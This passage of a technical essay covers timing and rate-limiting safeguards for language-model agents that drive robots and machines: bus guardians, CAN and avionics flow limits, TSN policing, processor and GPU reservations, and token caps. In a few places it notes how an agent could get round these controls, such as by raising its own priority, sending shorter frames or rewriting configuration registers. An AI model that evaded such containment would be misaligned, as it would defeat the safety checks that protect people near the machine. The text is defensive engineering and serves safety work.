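A bus guardian is a separate circuit that controls whether a device can transmit. It works most simply on a network where devices transmit on a schedule. In the Time-Triggered Protocol, for example, each device has its own slot in a repeating schedule. The guardian has a copy of the schedule and connects the device's transmitter only during that slot.

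Suppose the schedule repeats every 10 ms and the agent's computer has a slot of 0.5 ms. However many messages it tries to send, it can use only 5% of the network's time. The device that sends the stop message has its own slot and never waits more than about 10 ms for it. Or's warehouse robot would travel 12 millimetres in that time. The wait is longer than for a high-priority message on CAN, but it doesn't depend on what the other devices do.

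A guardian can sit next to each device or in a central hub. Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues compared the two layouts on hardware in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture with Bus and Star*, injecting faults through software and by bombarding chips with heavy ions. When the devices shared a bus, errors spread from the faulty device to others. The researchers repeated the experiments with a star layout, in which every device connects to a central coupler that isolates faults, and observed no spreading.

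The result favours the central layout, plausibly because a guardian beside a device may share its power supply or clock and fail along with it. The test used accidental faults, but a guardian in the hub should contain a deliberate flood just as well if the agent can't alter the guardian's schedule, because that schedule is fixed whatever the messages contain.

FlexRay, a faster network for cars, also gives devices fixed slots in part of each cycle. But its developers published only a preliminary specification for the guardian, so a FlexRay network may not have one. Without a guardian, a faulty device can transmit outside its slots.

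#### Guardians for CAN

CAN has no timetable, so a guardian has to calculate when a message is due. Broster and Burns's guardian uses earlier messages to predict a window in which the next should appear. In *An Analysable Bus-Guardian for Event-Triggered Communication* (2003), they concede that it can't detect all babbling, but show that the effect of what it misses is small and has an upper bound. Engineers can therefore account for that effect when calculating waiting times.

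For example, suppose the agent should send a message every 10 ms, but each one may be up to 2 ms late. Two correct messages can then be as little as 8 ms apart, so the guardian has to allow that spacing. A faulty agent that sent a message every 8 ms would look correct to the guardian but use about 3.4% of the bus instead of 2.7%. The engineer should do the calculation with 3.4%.

Newer designs put the limit into the CAN hardware. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes a controller that starts a counter at the first request to send and discards any later request that comes too soon. The counter doesn't restrict the first request, so if a restart also resets the counter, a device that keeps restarting could send one unrestricted message after each restart. The settings are in registers, which the agent's software must not be able to write to.

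The chip maker NXP places its limit in the transceiver, the part that drives the wires. According to the company's description of its *TJA115x Secure CAN Transceiver Family*, the transceiver uses a "leaky bucket", which works like a token bucket in reverse, to add up how long its device's messages occupy the bus. If the bucket overflows, the transceiver invalidates the message on the bus and disconnects the device.

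Disconnecting a device protects the others on the network more thoroughly than discarding individual messages, but it also blocks any useful messages the device was sending. If the same computer runs the agent and reports the robot's distance to obstacles, a burst of commands could cut off both the agent and the distance reports. The machine also needs a watchdog to detect that messages have stopped.

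A sender could block a CAN bus without completing a single message, so counting messages isn't enough to prevent this. CAN devices respond to a malformed message by sending an error signal, and *FAV-NSS* describes attacks that deliberately provoke these signals to stifle the bus. If the agent's computer has no direct electrical connection to the bus and hands its commands to a separate microcontroller, the computer can't put malformed messages on the bus, and the microcontroller can count what the computer sends.

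### Flow limits on aircraft

Aircraft networks limit each flow of messages separately. ARINC 664, the standard for Ethernet in avionics, calls a flow from one sender to one or more receivers a "virtual link". Nelson's *ARINC 664p7 Traffic Shaping Features* explains the two main limits on each link. A sender may transmit at most one frame (a single Ethernet message) per virtual link in each "bandwidth allocation gap", and no frame may exceed the maximum size set for that link.

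A virtual link with a 2 ms gap and a 200-byte maximum can therefore carry at most

200 × 8 bits / 0.002 s = 800 kilobits per second

which is 0.8% of a 100-megabit link. Ethernet adds about 20 bytes of spacing and start-up bits to each frame, so the real share is nearer 0.9%.

The gap must be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 ms. An agent that sends 50 commands per second sends one every 20 ms. A 32 ms gap would hold some of them back, so the engineer has to choose 16 ms, which allows 62.5 per second. Even the longest gap barely restricts slow agents. In the ten minutes between Joo and Kim's prompts, a 128 ms gap would let through almost 4,700 messages. The network limit protects other traffic in this case, but the gate still has to enforce the waiting time between setpoint changes.

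ARINC 664 enforces the limits in two places. The sending computer spaces out its own frames, which keeps a working sender within its limits without losing any messages. The switches then check the frames again, typically with a token bucket for each virtual link, because a faulty sender may no longer space them out.

The switches also discard a frame if it is corrupted, is larger or smaller than its virtual link allows, or arrives at the wrong socket, according to IEEE 802.1's *Aerospace Bridge Policing and Stream Isolation Requirements* (2021). The socket check blocks frames from the agent's computer that are labelled as belonging to the stop command's virtual link, as long as that computer and the device that sends the stop command use different sockets.

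A virtual link can also contain several queues that take turns, each guaranteed at least a quarter of the link's capacity. If the agent's commands and the stop message had separate queues on a link with a 2 ms gap, the stop message would leave within about 8 ms. It's usually better to give the stop message its own virtual link. The switches have two priority levels, so the engineer can also give it priority over the agent's commands.

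### How long a stop message can wait

Once every flow has a limit, an engineer can calculate the longest delay at a switch. The method comes from network calculus, the mathematics of worst-case delays in networks.

Suppose the messages entering a queue fit a token bucket, measured in bits this time, with burst b and long-run rate r. The switch may take a time T before it starts to send, and then sends at C bits per second. Start the clock at the last moment when the queue was empty. By time t, at most b + r·t bits have arrived. If the last of them has to wait for a time d, it has left once the switch has sent everything up to that bit:

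C × (t + d − T) = b + r·t

Solving for d gives

d = T + b/C − (1 − r/C) × t

If r is no greater than C, the last term can only reduce the delay. The longest wait therefore occurs at t = 0, when the whole burst arrives at once:

d ≤ T + b/C

If r is greater than C, the queue keeps growing and no bound exists.

As an example, suppose the agent's commands and the stop message share one queue on a 100-megabit link. The agent may send bursts of ten 200-byte frames, or 16,000 bits, and 800 kilobits per second in the long run. The stop message is 64 bytes, or 512 bits, so b is 16,512 bits and b/C is 165 microseconds. A 1,500-byte frame from another queue may have just started, which takes 120 microseconds, and the switch needs perhaps 10 microseconds to process a frame. T is then 130 microseconds, and the stop message arrives within

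130 + 165 = 295 microseconds

The spacing between Ethernet frames adds a delay of about 20 microseconds. Or's robot would travel less than half a millimetre in that time, so the delay is a very small part of the time it would take to cause harm.

Without a limit on the agent, b could be as large as the switch's memory. A full one-megabyte queue takes 80 ms to empty, and the robot travels almost 10 centimetres in that time. A stop message that arrives when the queue is full may even be discarded.

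The bound covers all traffic in the queue, so every flow that shares the queue needs a limit, not just the agent's. For example, an unlimited camera stream in the same queue would invalidate the calculation.

If the agent's commands have priority over the stop message, the stop message gets only the capacity they leave over. With b and r now describing the agent's commands and s the length of the stop message, the bound becomes

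d ≤ (C·T + b + s) / (C − r)

For the second row of the CAN table, C is 500,000 bits per second, C·T is one message of 135 bits, b is 675 bits, r is 13,500 bits per second and s is 135 bits. The bound is 1.94 ms and the direct count gave 1.89 ms. They differ because the formula treats messages as a continuous flow of bits.

On a path through several switches, the engineer can add up the delay bounds for each switch. The delay at each switch also enlarges the burst that reaches the next one, but in this case by only about 240 bits.

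### Time-Sensitive Networking

Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) is a set of standards that add schedules and limits to ordinary Ethernet. One of them, IEEE 802.1Qbv, controls when a switch sends traffic. Each outgoing port has up to eight queues, and a repeating schedule opens and closes a gate for each queue. The gates hold or release traffic but don't check the commands in it. The schedule can close the gates for all other queues while a stop message passes, so the message doesn't wait behind other traffic.

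IEEE 802.1Qci controls what a switch accepts. IEEE 802.1's *P802.1Qci* gives its purposes as including the detection and mitigation of disruptive transmissions. Each incoming frame passes through three stages, as *P4-PSFP* (2023) describes:

1. A stream filter identifies which flow the frame belongs to. It can also reject frames above a maximum size.
2. A stream gate drops the frame if it arrives outside that flow's scheduled window.
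3. A flow meter drops or marks the frame if the flow has exceeded its permitted rate or burst.

An engineer can configure the switch to drop only the offending frames or to block the whole flow after a violation.

Limiting each flow separately protects the other flows better than setting one limit for the group. Suppose two flows may each send 20 megabits per second, and a fault makes one send 35. A combined limit of 40 would drop frames from both, because the total is 55, whereas separate limits of 20 would drop frames only from the faulty flow. Linköping University's teaching slides, *Ingress Filtering and Policing*, draw this contrast between per-stream and per-class filters.

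The flow meter counts bytes, which can be a serious weakness when it is used to limit an agent. Each second, a flow limited to 800 kilobits per second can carry 500 frames of 200 bytes or about 1,560 frames of 64 bytes, so an agent could triple its message rate by sending shorter commands. ARINC 664 switches can prevent this by counting frames or by rejecting frames that are too short. A 2021 IEEE 802.1 comparison found neither function in 802.1Qci, but argued that this shouldn't matter if the policing protects the network's own resources. That is reasonable for the network, but a byte limit doesn't protect a machine that moves one increment per message, so the gate has to count messages itself.

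#### Short frames that displace other traffic

Frames that are too short can also disrupt the network's schedule. Jabbar and Markham (2026) work through a case for GE Aerospace in *Filtering Enhancements for Dependable Networks*. Two flows, A and B, share one queue of a switch on a gigabit network. A's 625-byte frame takes 5 microseconds to send, and B's 1,500-byte frame takes 12. In each 1-millisecond cycle, the switch opens the queue for A from 14 to 19 microseconds and for B from 22 to 34.

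Now B's sender develops a fault and sends a frame of 500 bytes instead of 1,500. The shorter frame fully arrives after 11 microseconds instead of 19, so it enters the queue ahead of A's frame and leaves in A's window. A's frame no longer fits in the rest of that window and has to wait until 22 microseconds, so it arrives 8 microseconds late.

Policing at this switch doesn't help, because B's frame arrives within its permitted window and is below its maximum size. Policing at a later switch would make things worse, because both frames would reach it at the wrong time and it would drop both. If A carried the stop message and B carried the agent's commands, a fault in the agent's computer would make the network discard the stop message in every cycle.

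Wider gaps between the windows would prevent this, but Jabbar and Markham estimate that a link used only for scheduled traffic could then carry about half as much. They propose adding a minimum frame size to the standard's filters, so that the first switch drops B's short frame. Until switches support this, an engineer can put the stop message in a separate queue. B's frame then can't get ahead of it, because B's queue is closed during A's window. Each port has eight queues, so this works for the stop message and a few other flows, but not for every flow on an aircraft.

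#### The industrial and aerospace profiles

TSN has so many optional parts that two products can both support it and have little in common. A profile selects the parts and settings for one industry. The aerospace profile, a joint standard of IEEE and the engineering society SAE, was approved in September 2025 and published that November, according to IEEE 802.1's *P802.1DP*. Jabbar edited the profile, so he knew well what it left open when he made his March 2026 proposal.

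The industrial profile is newer. It passed its final international ballot unanimously on 1 May 2026 (Proell, 2026, *Status Update IEC/IEEE 60802*), and its first edition, *Time-sensitive networking profile for industrial automation* (IEC/IEEE, 2026), is dated June. By July, the working group had drafted a request to begin a revision, and an industry group was still developing a common test plan (IEEE 802.1, *Time-Sensitive Networking for Industrial Automation*).

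In its 2021 document, the aerospace group expected policing for all time-critical flows, including between switches, so that a faulty switch can't disturb the rest of the network. But that was an early expectation, and a buyer can't infer from it, or from "TSN" on a data sheet, what a particular switch does. Anyone who relies on policing needs to know whether the switch supports 802.1Qci in hardware, how many flows it can police separately, and what it does with a flow missing from its configuration.

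Linux has also supported this kind of policing since kernel version 5.8, in software or on a few devices, according to *The TSN Building Blocks in Linux* (2022). This is convenient for a prototype, but in a finished machine the policing, like the gate, should run on hardware that the agent can't reprogram.

### Clocks, configuration and dropped commands

A scheduled window only works if the sender's clock and the switch's clock agree. In Jabbar and Markham's example, A's arrival window is exactly as long as its frame, so an error of one microsecond would make the switch drop a correct frame. Real schedules need a margin for clock error. An IEEE amendment published in 2026 keeps the network synchronised if the main clock or a network path fails, according to Network Time Foundation's *IEEE Publishes IEEE Std 802.1ASed-2026 (Fault-Tolerant Timing with Time Integrity)*.

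Flow meters don't need synchronised clocks, since each switch only has to measure elapsed time. They suit language-model agents better than scheduled windows do, because an agent's response time varies and it could easily miss its window. Scheduled windows make more sense for the regular stream of motor commands that leaves the gate.

Policing also depends on an exact description of the traffic. *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars* (2021) explains that car makers fix each flow's timing, bandwidth and bursts during design, and that the policing settings have to match these exactly. An exact match is harder to maintain for an agent that engineers retrain or replace every few months. Suppose a robot policy sends chunks of 50 actions for an arm with seven motors, using four bytes per value. Each chunk takes 1,400 bytes and fits into one Ethernet frame. If a new version controls two arms, each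 chunk takes 2,800 bytes and needs two frames. A limit of one frame per chunk would then discard the second frame, even though the agent was working correctly. Engineers should update the traffic description and repeat the delay calculation whenever they change the agent.

When a limit takes effect, the network drops the frames that exceed it, regardless of what they command. An agent that sends ten times its permitted rate loses about nine of every ten commands. An arm that receives absolute positions still follows roughly the right path, but one that receives increments covers about a tenth of the intended distance, and the agent's estimate of the arm's position soon becomes wrong unless the agent reads the actual position. The commands that get through may also be out of date. A token bucket accepts the start of a burst and drops the rest, so if the agent sends a burst of "forward" commands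 followed by "brake", the network may deliver every "forward" and discard the "brake".

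## Limiting the agent's share of the processor

A stop command that arrives on time can still take effect late if the receiving computer is busy. When the agent shares a computer with the gate, the watchdog or the conventional controller, a slow inference can delay any of these, even if every command the agent sends is harmless.

Suppose three programs share one core of a warehouse robot's processor. The motor controller needs 1 ms in every 5 ms, the agent 6 ms in every 20 ms, and an obstacle check 8 ms in every 50 ms, so together they use 66% of the core's time. Engineers often give higher priority to programs that run more often. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno cite a classic result that programs prioritised this way always finish on time if their combined use is below 69%.

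But the result assumes that no program exceeds its worst-case execution time. If one inference takes 60 ms of processor time instead of 6, the agent and the motor controller occupy the core for 75 ms. The obstacle check misses its deadline, and at 1.2 m/s the robot travels 9 centimetres before the check can start.

Engineers can prevent this with priorities, processor reservations, fixed time partitions or a separate microcontroller, in increasing order of strength.

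### Priorities

The simplest remedy is to give the agent the lowest priority, however often it runs. In the example, the agent still finishes within 18 ms in normal operation, and an overrun delays only the agent.

This works only if the agent can't raise its own priority, which a language-model agent with administrator rights could do. The controller also must never wait for the agent. If both use the same data and the agent has locked it, the controller has to wait until the agent releases the lock, and other programs may interrupt the agent, prolonging the wait. Real-time operating systems can shorten this wait by temporarily raising the priority of the program holding the lock, but it's safer if the controller and the agent share no locks.

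Priorities don't cap any program's running time, so a fault in a high-priority program still delays everything below it.

### Processor reservations

A reservation gives a program a budget of processor time in each period. The operating system counts the time the program uses and suspends it when the budget runs out.

Linux can reserve processor time for a program through a scheduling class called SCHED_DEADLINE. It runs the program with the nearest deadline first and enforces budgets with a rule called the constant bandwidth server. In the original rule, a program that uses up its budget gets a new one, but its deadline moves one period later, so programs with earlier deadlines run first. Linux is stricter and suspends the program until its next period. It also refuses new reservations that would take the total above a set limit, by default 95% of the processor. On several cores, staying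 within this limit doesn't guarantee that programs meet every deadline, so the engineer should confine critical programs to particular cores.

Linux runs SCHED_DEADLINE programs before all programs with fixed priorities. If an engineer gives the agent a 4 ms reservation and leaves the controller at the highest fixed priority, the agent runs first, and the controller may wait 4 ms at a time. A reservation also covers only one thread, and inference software often starts many. Linux's control groups can cap the processor time of all the agent's ordinary threads together, but such a cap doesn't guarantee time to any program.

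#### A share of 20% and a wait of 32 ms

A reservation guarantees how much time a program gets but not when. Shin and Lee (2008), in *Compositional Real-Time Scheduling Framework with Periodic Model*, describe a reservation by its budget Θ and its period Π. Take a budget of 4 ms in every 20 ms. The program may receive its 4 ms at the very start of one period and at the very end of the next. In between, it waits for the last 16 ms of one period and the first 16 ms of the other:

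2 × (Π − Θ) = 2 × (20 − 4) = 32 ms

Suppose an engineer places a control loop that needs 1 ms in every 10 ms inside this reservation. The loop has 20% of the processor, twice what it needs, but a gap of 32 ms contains at least two complete cycles, and the loop misses them all. Even one of Cao and colleagues' small networks, which need far less computing time, could leave a drone without a new rotor command for more than 32 ms if it ran in the same reservation.

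Shin and Lee's test compares the most time the programs can demand in any interval with the least that the reservation can supply. For a single loop that needs e ms in every p ms, with e no larger than Θ, the test reduces to

2 × (Π − Θ) + e ≤ p

With the original period of 20 ms, the loop would need a budget of at least 15.5 ms, or 78% of the processor. A budget of 1 ms in every 5 ms also meets the deadline, since 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, and uses only 20%. The engineer should therefore choose a period that suits the loop's deadline before setting the share. Very short periods waste processor time, though, because the processor switches between programs more often.

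The same calculation applies when the reservation limits the agent. If each command takes 8 ms of processor time, an agent limited to 4 ms in every 20 ms may need 32 + 4 + 20 = 56 ms to produce a command, so a watchdog with a 50 ms timeout would sometimes stop a healthy machine.

#### When the program itself is late

A budget keeps an overrunning program from delaying the others, but de Niza and colleagues point out that the program's own result still arrives late. They solve this by reserving the last part of the budget for a short, verified routine that sends a safe default command.

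A test of the idea used a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. The program with the unpredictable running time was a safety check, which used a general-purpose theorem prover to decide whether each movement was allowed. When the check took too long, the routine told the drone to hover, which kept it inside the fence. If the check finished afterwards, its answer was based on old position data, so the engineer also had to decide whether to discard it.

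### Fixed time partitions

ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft software, divides software into partitions and gives each one fixed windows of processor time in a repeating schedule. Each partition also has its own memory region, so a faulty program can't overwrite another partition's data.

If a program's 4 ms window always comes at the same point in a 20 ms schedule, the gap between windows is always 16 ms instead of up to 32 ms. That is still too long for the 10 ms loop, but two 2 ms windows starting 10 ms apart would leave gaps of only 8 ms. If the engineer also synchronises the loop with the schedule, the loop runs once in every window.

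Partitions waste processor time because a program that finishes early usually leaves the rest of its window idle. But on a single core, a program's windows don't depend on what the other programs do, so engineers can test the controller once and replace the agent without repeating the whole timing analysis. This advantage weakens when partitions run on several cores at once, because they compete for memory.

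### Dropping less critical work

Guarantees based on worst-case execution times can reserve far more processor time than programs use, because the proven bound may be several times the longest time anyone has measured. In 2007, Steve Vestal proposed giving each program several estimates of its execution time, with larger estimates for higher levels of assurance. Later mixed-criticality schedulers built on this idea by allocating time according to the smaller estimates and dropping less critical work if critical work exceeds its smaller estimate.

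Suppose an agent needs 3 ms of processor time in every 10 ms. A safety check has to finish within 25 ms and normally needs at most 10 ms of processor time, but its proven upper bound is 18 ms. If the check had priority, the agent might take 13 ms to finish and miss its deadline in normal operation. If the agent has priority, both normally finish on time, but a check that needed the full 18 ms would finish after 27 ms, which is 2 ms late.

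A mixed-criticality scheduler gives the agent priority and tracks how much processor time the check uses. If the check has used 10 ms without finishing, the scheduler suspends the agent. This happens after 16 ms at the latest, and the check then needs at most 8 ms more, so it finishes within 24 ms.

Dropping the agent is safe only if the machine can operate without it. The gate can't distinguish a suspended agent from a crashed one, so the watchdog will trigger the safe reaction if the suspension lasts too long. The software that steers a driverless vehicle through a bend can't be classed as less critical unless a backup controller can take over immediately.

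### Competing for memory

All of these schedulers divide processor time, but programs that run simultaneously also share the connection to memory. On many robot computers, the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the agent also uses the same memory as the main processor. Zhang and Ma (2026) write in *Ripple* that sharing memory makes the computer cheaper and smaller and avoids copying data.

Zhang and Ma ran four typical tasks, including obstacle mapping and distance estimation from two cameras, on the main processor of a DGX Spark while its GPU ran a language model. The DGX Spark is a small NVIDIA computer with the same rated memory bandwidth as the company's Jetson Thor robot computer. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the language model didn't slow them at all.

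A slowdown like this can make a task overrun its reservation even when it gets all of its reserved processor time. A task that normally needs 3 ms fits into a budget of 4 ms, but at 1.7 to 2.5 times the duration it needs 5.1 to 7.5 ms and has to continue in the next period. A gate that handles a few numbers would probably slow down much less than obstacle mapping, which moves about a gigabyte per run in Zhang and Ma's tests. An engineer should still measure the gate's slowdown, because other programs can push its code and data out of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that cores often share.

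Contention also slows the agent. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) cites studies in which memory contention alone slowed robot policies from about 30 frames per second to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor load.

Isolating a core doesn't prevent every delay either. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, gave the program that starts work on the GPU its own core on a workstation, then loaded the other cores with file and memory operations. All the cores still shared the operating system and the GPU driver. One image-recognition network typically took 0.8 ms, but its slowest run took 98 ms longer than its fastest. The researchers, who work for NVIDIA, propose keeping the whole loop on the GPU, which reduced that difference to less than 0.1 ms. They also argue that robot computers have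 too few cores to dedicate one to each of the tens or hundreds of sensors and actuators on a complex robot.

#### Memory-bandwidth regulation

*ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual defence, a regulator that uses counters in the processor to track how much memory traffic the less critical programs cause. When those programs exceed their budget, the regulator halts them until the next time window. MemGuard, an early and widely used version, does this for each core.

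Suppose the agent's cores are allowed to move 2 megabytes per millisecond. A program that reads 30 gigabytes per second uses this up in 67 microseconds, then has to wait for the rest of the millisecond. But if the regulator reads the counter only once per millisecond, the program may have moved 30 megabytes before the regulator stops it. ROSGuard accepts control on a scale of milliseconds so that it can run on ordinary Linux with ROS 2, and its designers consider that sufficient for many robots. It may not be sufficient for a loop that has to finish within 1 ms.

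Counters in the processor cores also don't measure the GPU's traffic, and the DGX Spark has no accessible counters for its memory as a whole. Zhang and Ma's scheduler therefore calculates the traffic from the structure of the model. For each task on the main processor, it estimates

permitted GPU traffic = (deadline − time the task needs alone) / delay per gigabyte

If an obstacle map is due in 60 ms, takes 45 ms to compute on its own, and is delayed 5 ms by each gigabyte of GPU traffic, the GPU can move up to 3 gigabytes without making the map late. Producing one token with the smaller language model requires about 15 gigabytes of traffic, but running one layer requires only 0.39 gigabytes. The scheduler can therefore run about seven layers, then pause the model until the map is finished.

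Pausing only between tokens would be too infrequent, because one token took about 70 ms. In one test with that kind of pause, the worst-affected task missed 85% of its deadlines. The new scheduler kept every task within its target of 2% missed deadlines. For an obstacle map computed ten times per second, that target permits one late map every five seconds on average, which may be acceptable for mapping but is far too many for a gate.

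### Competing for the graphics processor

If a safety function runs its own neural network, it may also compete with the agent for the GPU. *VUDA* (2026) reports a test on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. A network that labels the parts of a street scene had to finish within 33 ms while another program drew graphics on the same GPU. With the default sharing, the network missed 80% of its deadlines. Adjusting priorities and time slices reduced this to 62% at best without lowering the graphics frame rate.

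The researchers then reserved half of the GPU's processing units for the network and changed how the two programs' work reached the GPU. All 1,861 inferences met the deadline, and the slowest finished 1.7 ms before it. The researchers had chosen a graphics load at which the methods would differ, so the 80% isn't typical, and three 20-second runs can't establish a worst case. But the test shows that priorities alone may not protect a safety function on a GPU.

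Better scheduling can reduce the problem but not remove it. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reordered GPU work by urgency on a self-driving bus and missed 61% fewer deadlines than an earlier scheduler.

GPU partitions differ in whether they separate memory as well as processing units. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, found that NVIDIA's strongest method, which divides both, gave good isolation on a data-centre GPU, although some inferences were still late at high load. The Jetson Orin computers they tested don't support this method, so on those they used "green contexts", which reserve processing units but leave the memory shared.

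Their tests also showed that two models can slow each other down by sharing a power limit. When the models ran on separate halves of a Jetson Orin Nano's GPU, the computer reached its limit of about 20 watts and cut the GPU's clock speed to roughly half, which slowed both models. On a larger Jetson with power to spare, the same kind of partition isolated the models almost completely. An engineer who tests a safety function while the agent is idle, or on a cool day, may miss this slowdown.

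### Sharing or separating

A separate microcontroller removes most of these problems for the gate, the watchdog and the motor controller, because it has its own processor and memory that the agent can't use. openpilot's gate runs on one partly for this reason.

| Where the gate runs | What it adds to the machine | Evidence the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the agent's cores, with higher priority | Nothing | Worst-case times for the gate and everything above it, and proof that the agent can't change priorities |
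| On the agent's computer, with reserved time and regulated memory | Unused computing time and more complex configuration | The same, plus the gate's slowdown under the heaviest memory, GPU and power load |
| On its own microcontroller | A small board, a link and a second program to maintain | Worst-case times for one small program, and the delay and failures of the link |

The evidence for sharing a processor is also harder to keep valid. A new version of the agent with a larger model may cause more memory traffic and draw more power, so the engineer has to measure the gate's slowdown again. If the gate runs on a separate microcontroller, a new model can't change how long the gate's code takes to run.

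A microcontroller costs a few dollars and weighs a few grams, so for most machines the communication delay matters more than price or weight. A serial link at 115,200 bits per second, sending ten bits for each byte, takes 8.7 ms to carry a 100-byte command, which is most of a 10 ms cycle. A 10-byte command takes 0.9 ms. If the fast control loop runs on the microcontroller and only setpoints cross the link, the delay affects the agent's commands but not the loop.

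Separation is incomplete if both computers share a power supply. When the agent begins a demanding inference, a sudden rise in the GPU's power draw could lower the voltage and restart the microcontroller. The microcontroller should have its own voltage regulator and a way to put the actuators into a safe state if its power fails.

Safety functions that interpret camera images are much harder to put on separate hardware, because they don't fit on a microcontroller. *Offload or Overload* (2026) found that robot workloads needed from about 2 to more than 120 gigabytes of memory. Martín and colleagues note that meeting safety standards often means doubling or tripling the computing hardware, and on a small robot or drone, a second GPU computer may weigh too much or drain the battery.

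Such a function can stay on the shared computer if the microcontroller checks how old its results are. If contention could delay the obstacle map of Or's warehouse robot by an extra tenth of a second, the robot's speed limit would have to drop from 1.2 m/s to about 1.08 m/s to keep its stopping distance at 0.75 metres. The microcontroller can enforce that limit and stop the robot if the map is even later, so a missed deadline on the shared computer delays the robot instead of causing a collision.

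## Where learned software misses its deadlines

How often a late result forces a machine to stop depends on the agent. Engineers can prove a worst-case execution time for a small neural network that does the same arithmetic every time, even though it learned its behaviour from data. That proof no longer holds if the network runs on shared or remote hardware, if the number of computing steps varies, or if the output can be any length.

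### Networks with a fixed running time

In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to control a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine very hot gas for fusion research. The network commanded the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second, so each calculation had to finish within 100 microseconds. The researchers kept the network small and compiled it to run on the tokamak's control computer.

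A layer that connects each of 256 inputs to each of 256 outputs does 65,536 multiplications, whatever the input values are. An analysis tool can therefore follow the program's only path and add up the longest time each instruction could take on a given processor. Unlike Cao and colleagues' measurements, this total also covers runs nobody has timed.

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends a tool that prepares neural networks for timing analysis in aircraft. ACETONE turns a trained network into plain C code, and a separate program estimates the code's worst-case execution time. The extension spreads the network's layers over several processor cores according to a schedule that it fixes in advance.

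Suppose a network has a first layer that takes at most 2 ms, two independent middle layers that take 5 ms each, and a last layer that takes 1 ms. One core needs 13 ms. If two cores run the middle layers side by side and need half a millisecond to pass a result between them, the network finishes within 8.5 ms.

That figure assumes the cores don't slow each other down when they use the same memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues don't model this effect and instead add a margin to every execution time. A margin of 20% would raise the bound to 10.2 ms. But in Zhang and Ma's tests, running a language model on the GPU made tasks on the main processor take at least 1.7 times as long, and a slowdown of 1.7 times would raise the bound to 14.5 ms. The engineer has to justify the margin for the actual computer with all its other software running.

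Special hardware can remove most of the interference. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor designed for neural networks. Each core can use only its own small memory, and a management core moves data between these memories on a fixed schedule. Only the main memory's response time still varies, so the schedule has to allow for its worst case. The processor supports only networks whose data flow doesn't depend on the input.

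Predictable hardware of this kind is slow. On a prototype running at 100 megahertz, one of the faster versions took about 729 million clock cycles, or 7.3 seconds, to multiply two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. A robot policy with 3 billion parameters does roughly three times that much arithmetic per token, which would take about 20 seconds. A finished chip would be faster, but this hardware is still far from being able to run the largest policies.

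The software that runs a neural network, called an inference engine, can also make its otherwise predictable timing unreliable. *ANIRA* (2025), a paper about neural networks in live audio software, tested three common inference engines. All three requested or released memory during inference. One of them, LibTorch, also used locks, and in its first runs of one network it opened files and deliberately paused. None of these operations has a dependable upper time limit on a normal operating system. A few warm-up runs before the machine starts would help, but LibTorch still performed such operations in later runs. For a fast control loop, it's safer to compile the network into code that reserves all its memory at the start.

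### What breaks the guarantee

Large models usually run on GPUs, whose timing Kirschner and colleagues describe as unpredictable because of how GPUs execute programs and share memory. Competition from other programs on the same GPU, covered in the previous section, makes the timing even less predictable.

If the model runs on another computer, the network adds delay. Black and colleagues cite 13 ms for π0 over a wired connection in perfect conditions, and expect more than 20 ms in realistic ones. In the real-robot tests of *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, the local network added 34 to 40 ms to each inference, and handling the data took another 10 to 20 ms. On a public cloud server, the request may also have to wait behind other customers' requests, possibly with no upper limit on the wait.

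The guarantee also fails when the number of computing steps varies, as it does in models that stop early on easy inputs. If the number is fixed, reducing it saves time. In *Same Path, Less Time*, a small robot policy called SmolVLA normally refines each chunk of actions in ten steps and takes about five control periods of 50 ms each. Reducing the ten steps to one cuts the time to one period.

People can also craft inputs that make some models run much longer than usual, so response times measured on ordinary inputs may not hold for hostile ones.

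### Language models and caps on output length

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its response time is therefore approximately

waiting time + time to read the prompt + number of tokens × time per token

If a model takes half a second to read the prompt and 20 ms to produce each token, a 50-token command takes 1.5 seconds. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning first increases that to 21.5 seconds.

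Neither delay matters much in a plant like Joo and Kim's, but on a robot both answers would be hopelessly late.

A cap of 200 tokens would limit the example model to 4.5 seconds, not counting waiting time. A cap limits the number of steps, but it limits the total time only if each step and the wait before the first one also have upper bounds.

A token cap also doesn't guarantee a complete or useful answer. The model might spend all 200 tokens on reasoning and never reach the command, or it might stop partway through the command. If the cap cuts off "set the valve to 15%" after the 1, a program that doesn't check for completeness could set the valve to 1%, which may pass the range check. The gate should therefore accept only commands with an explicit end, such as a closing bracket.

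#### Making the answer fit

*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to ensure that a capped answer is at least complete. The robot policy outputs movements as tokens, like a language model, and ordinary software converts them back into motor commands. The conversion works only if the tokens decode to exactly the right number of values, and different tokens can decode to different numbers of values.

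The program works out in advance which quantities of numbers can be filled with one remaining token, with two, and so on. During inference, it blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete the chunk. For example, suppose a chunk still needs 12 numbers, two tokens remain, and no token supplies more than 8. The program blocks a token that supplies only 3, because the last token couldn't supply the other 9.

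With a cap of 11 tokens, inference took at most about 183 ms on a desktop graphics card. With a cap of 20 tokens, used for a different robot data set, the maximum was about 302 ms. Each cap was long enough for 99% of the movements in its data set. Success rates fell when Lee and colleagues kept the cap but stopped blocking tokens.

When the original version of the policy can't convert the tokens, it outputs actions calculated from the statistics of its training data. This should worry anyone who designs a gate, because the robot receives a well-formed movement that has nothing to do with the scene in front of it. It would be much safer for the policy to return an error message.

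The 183 and 302 ms figures come from measurements, so they aren't worst-case execution times. The method also requires an upper bound on network delay, which Lee and colleagues assume exists. Even a complete chunk can contain poor actions.

### Moving while the next chunk is computed

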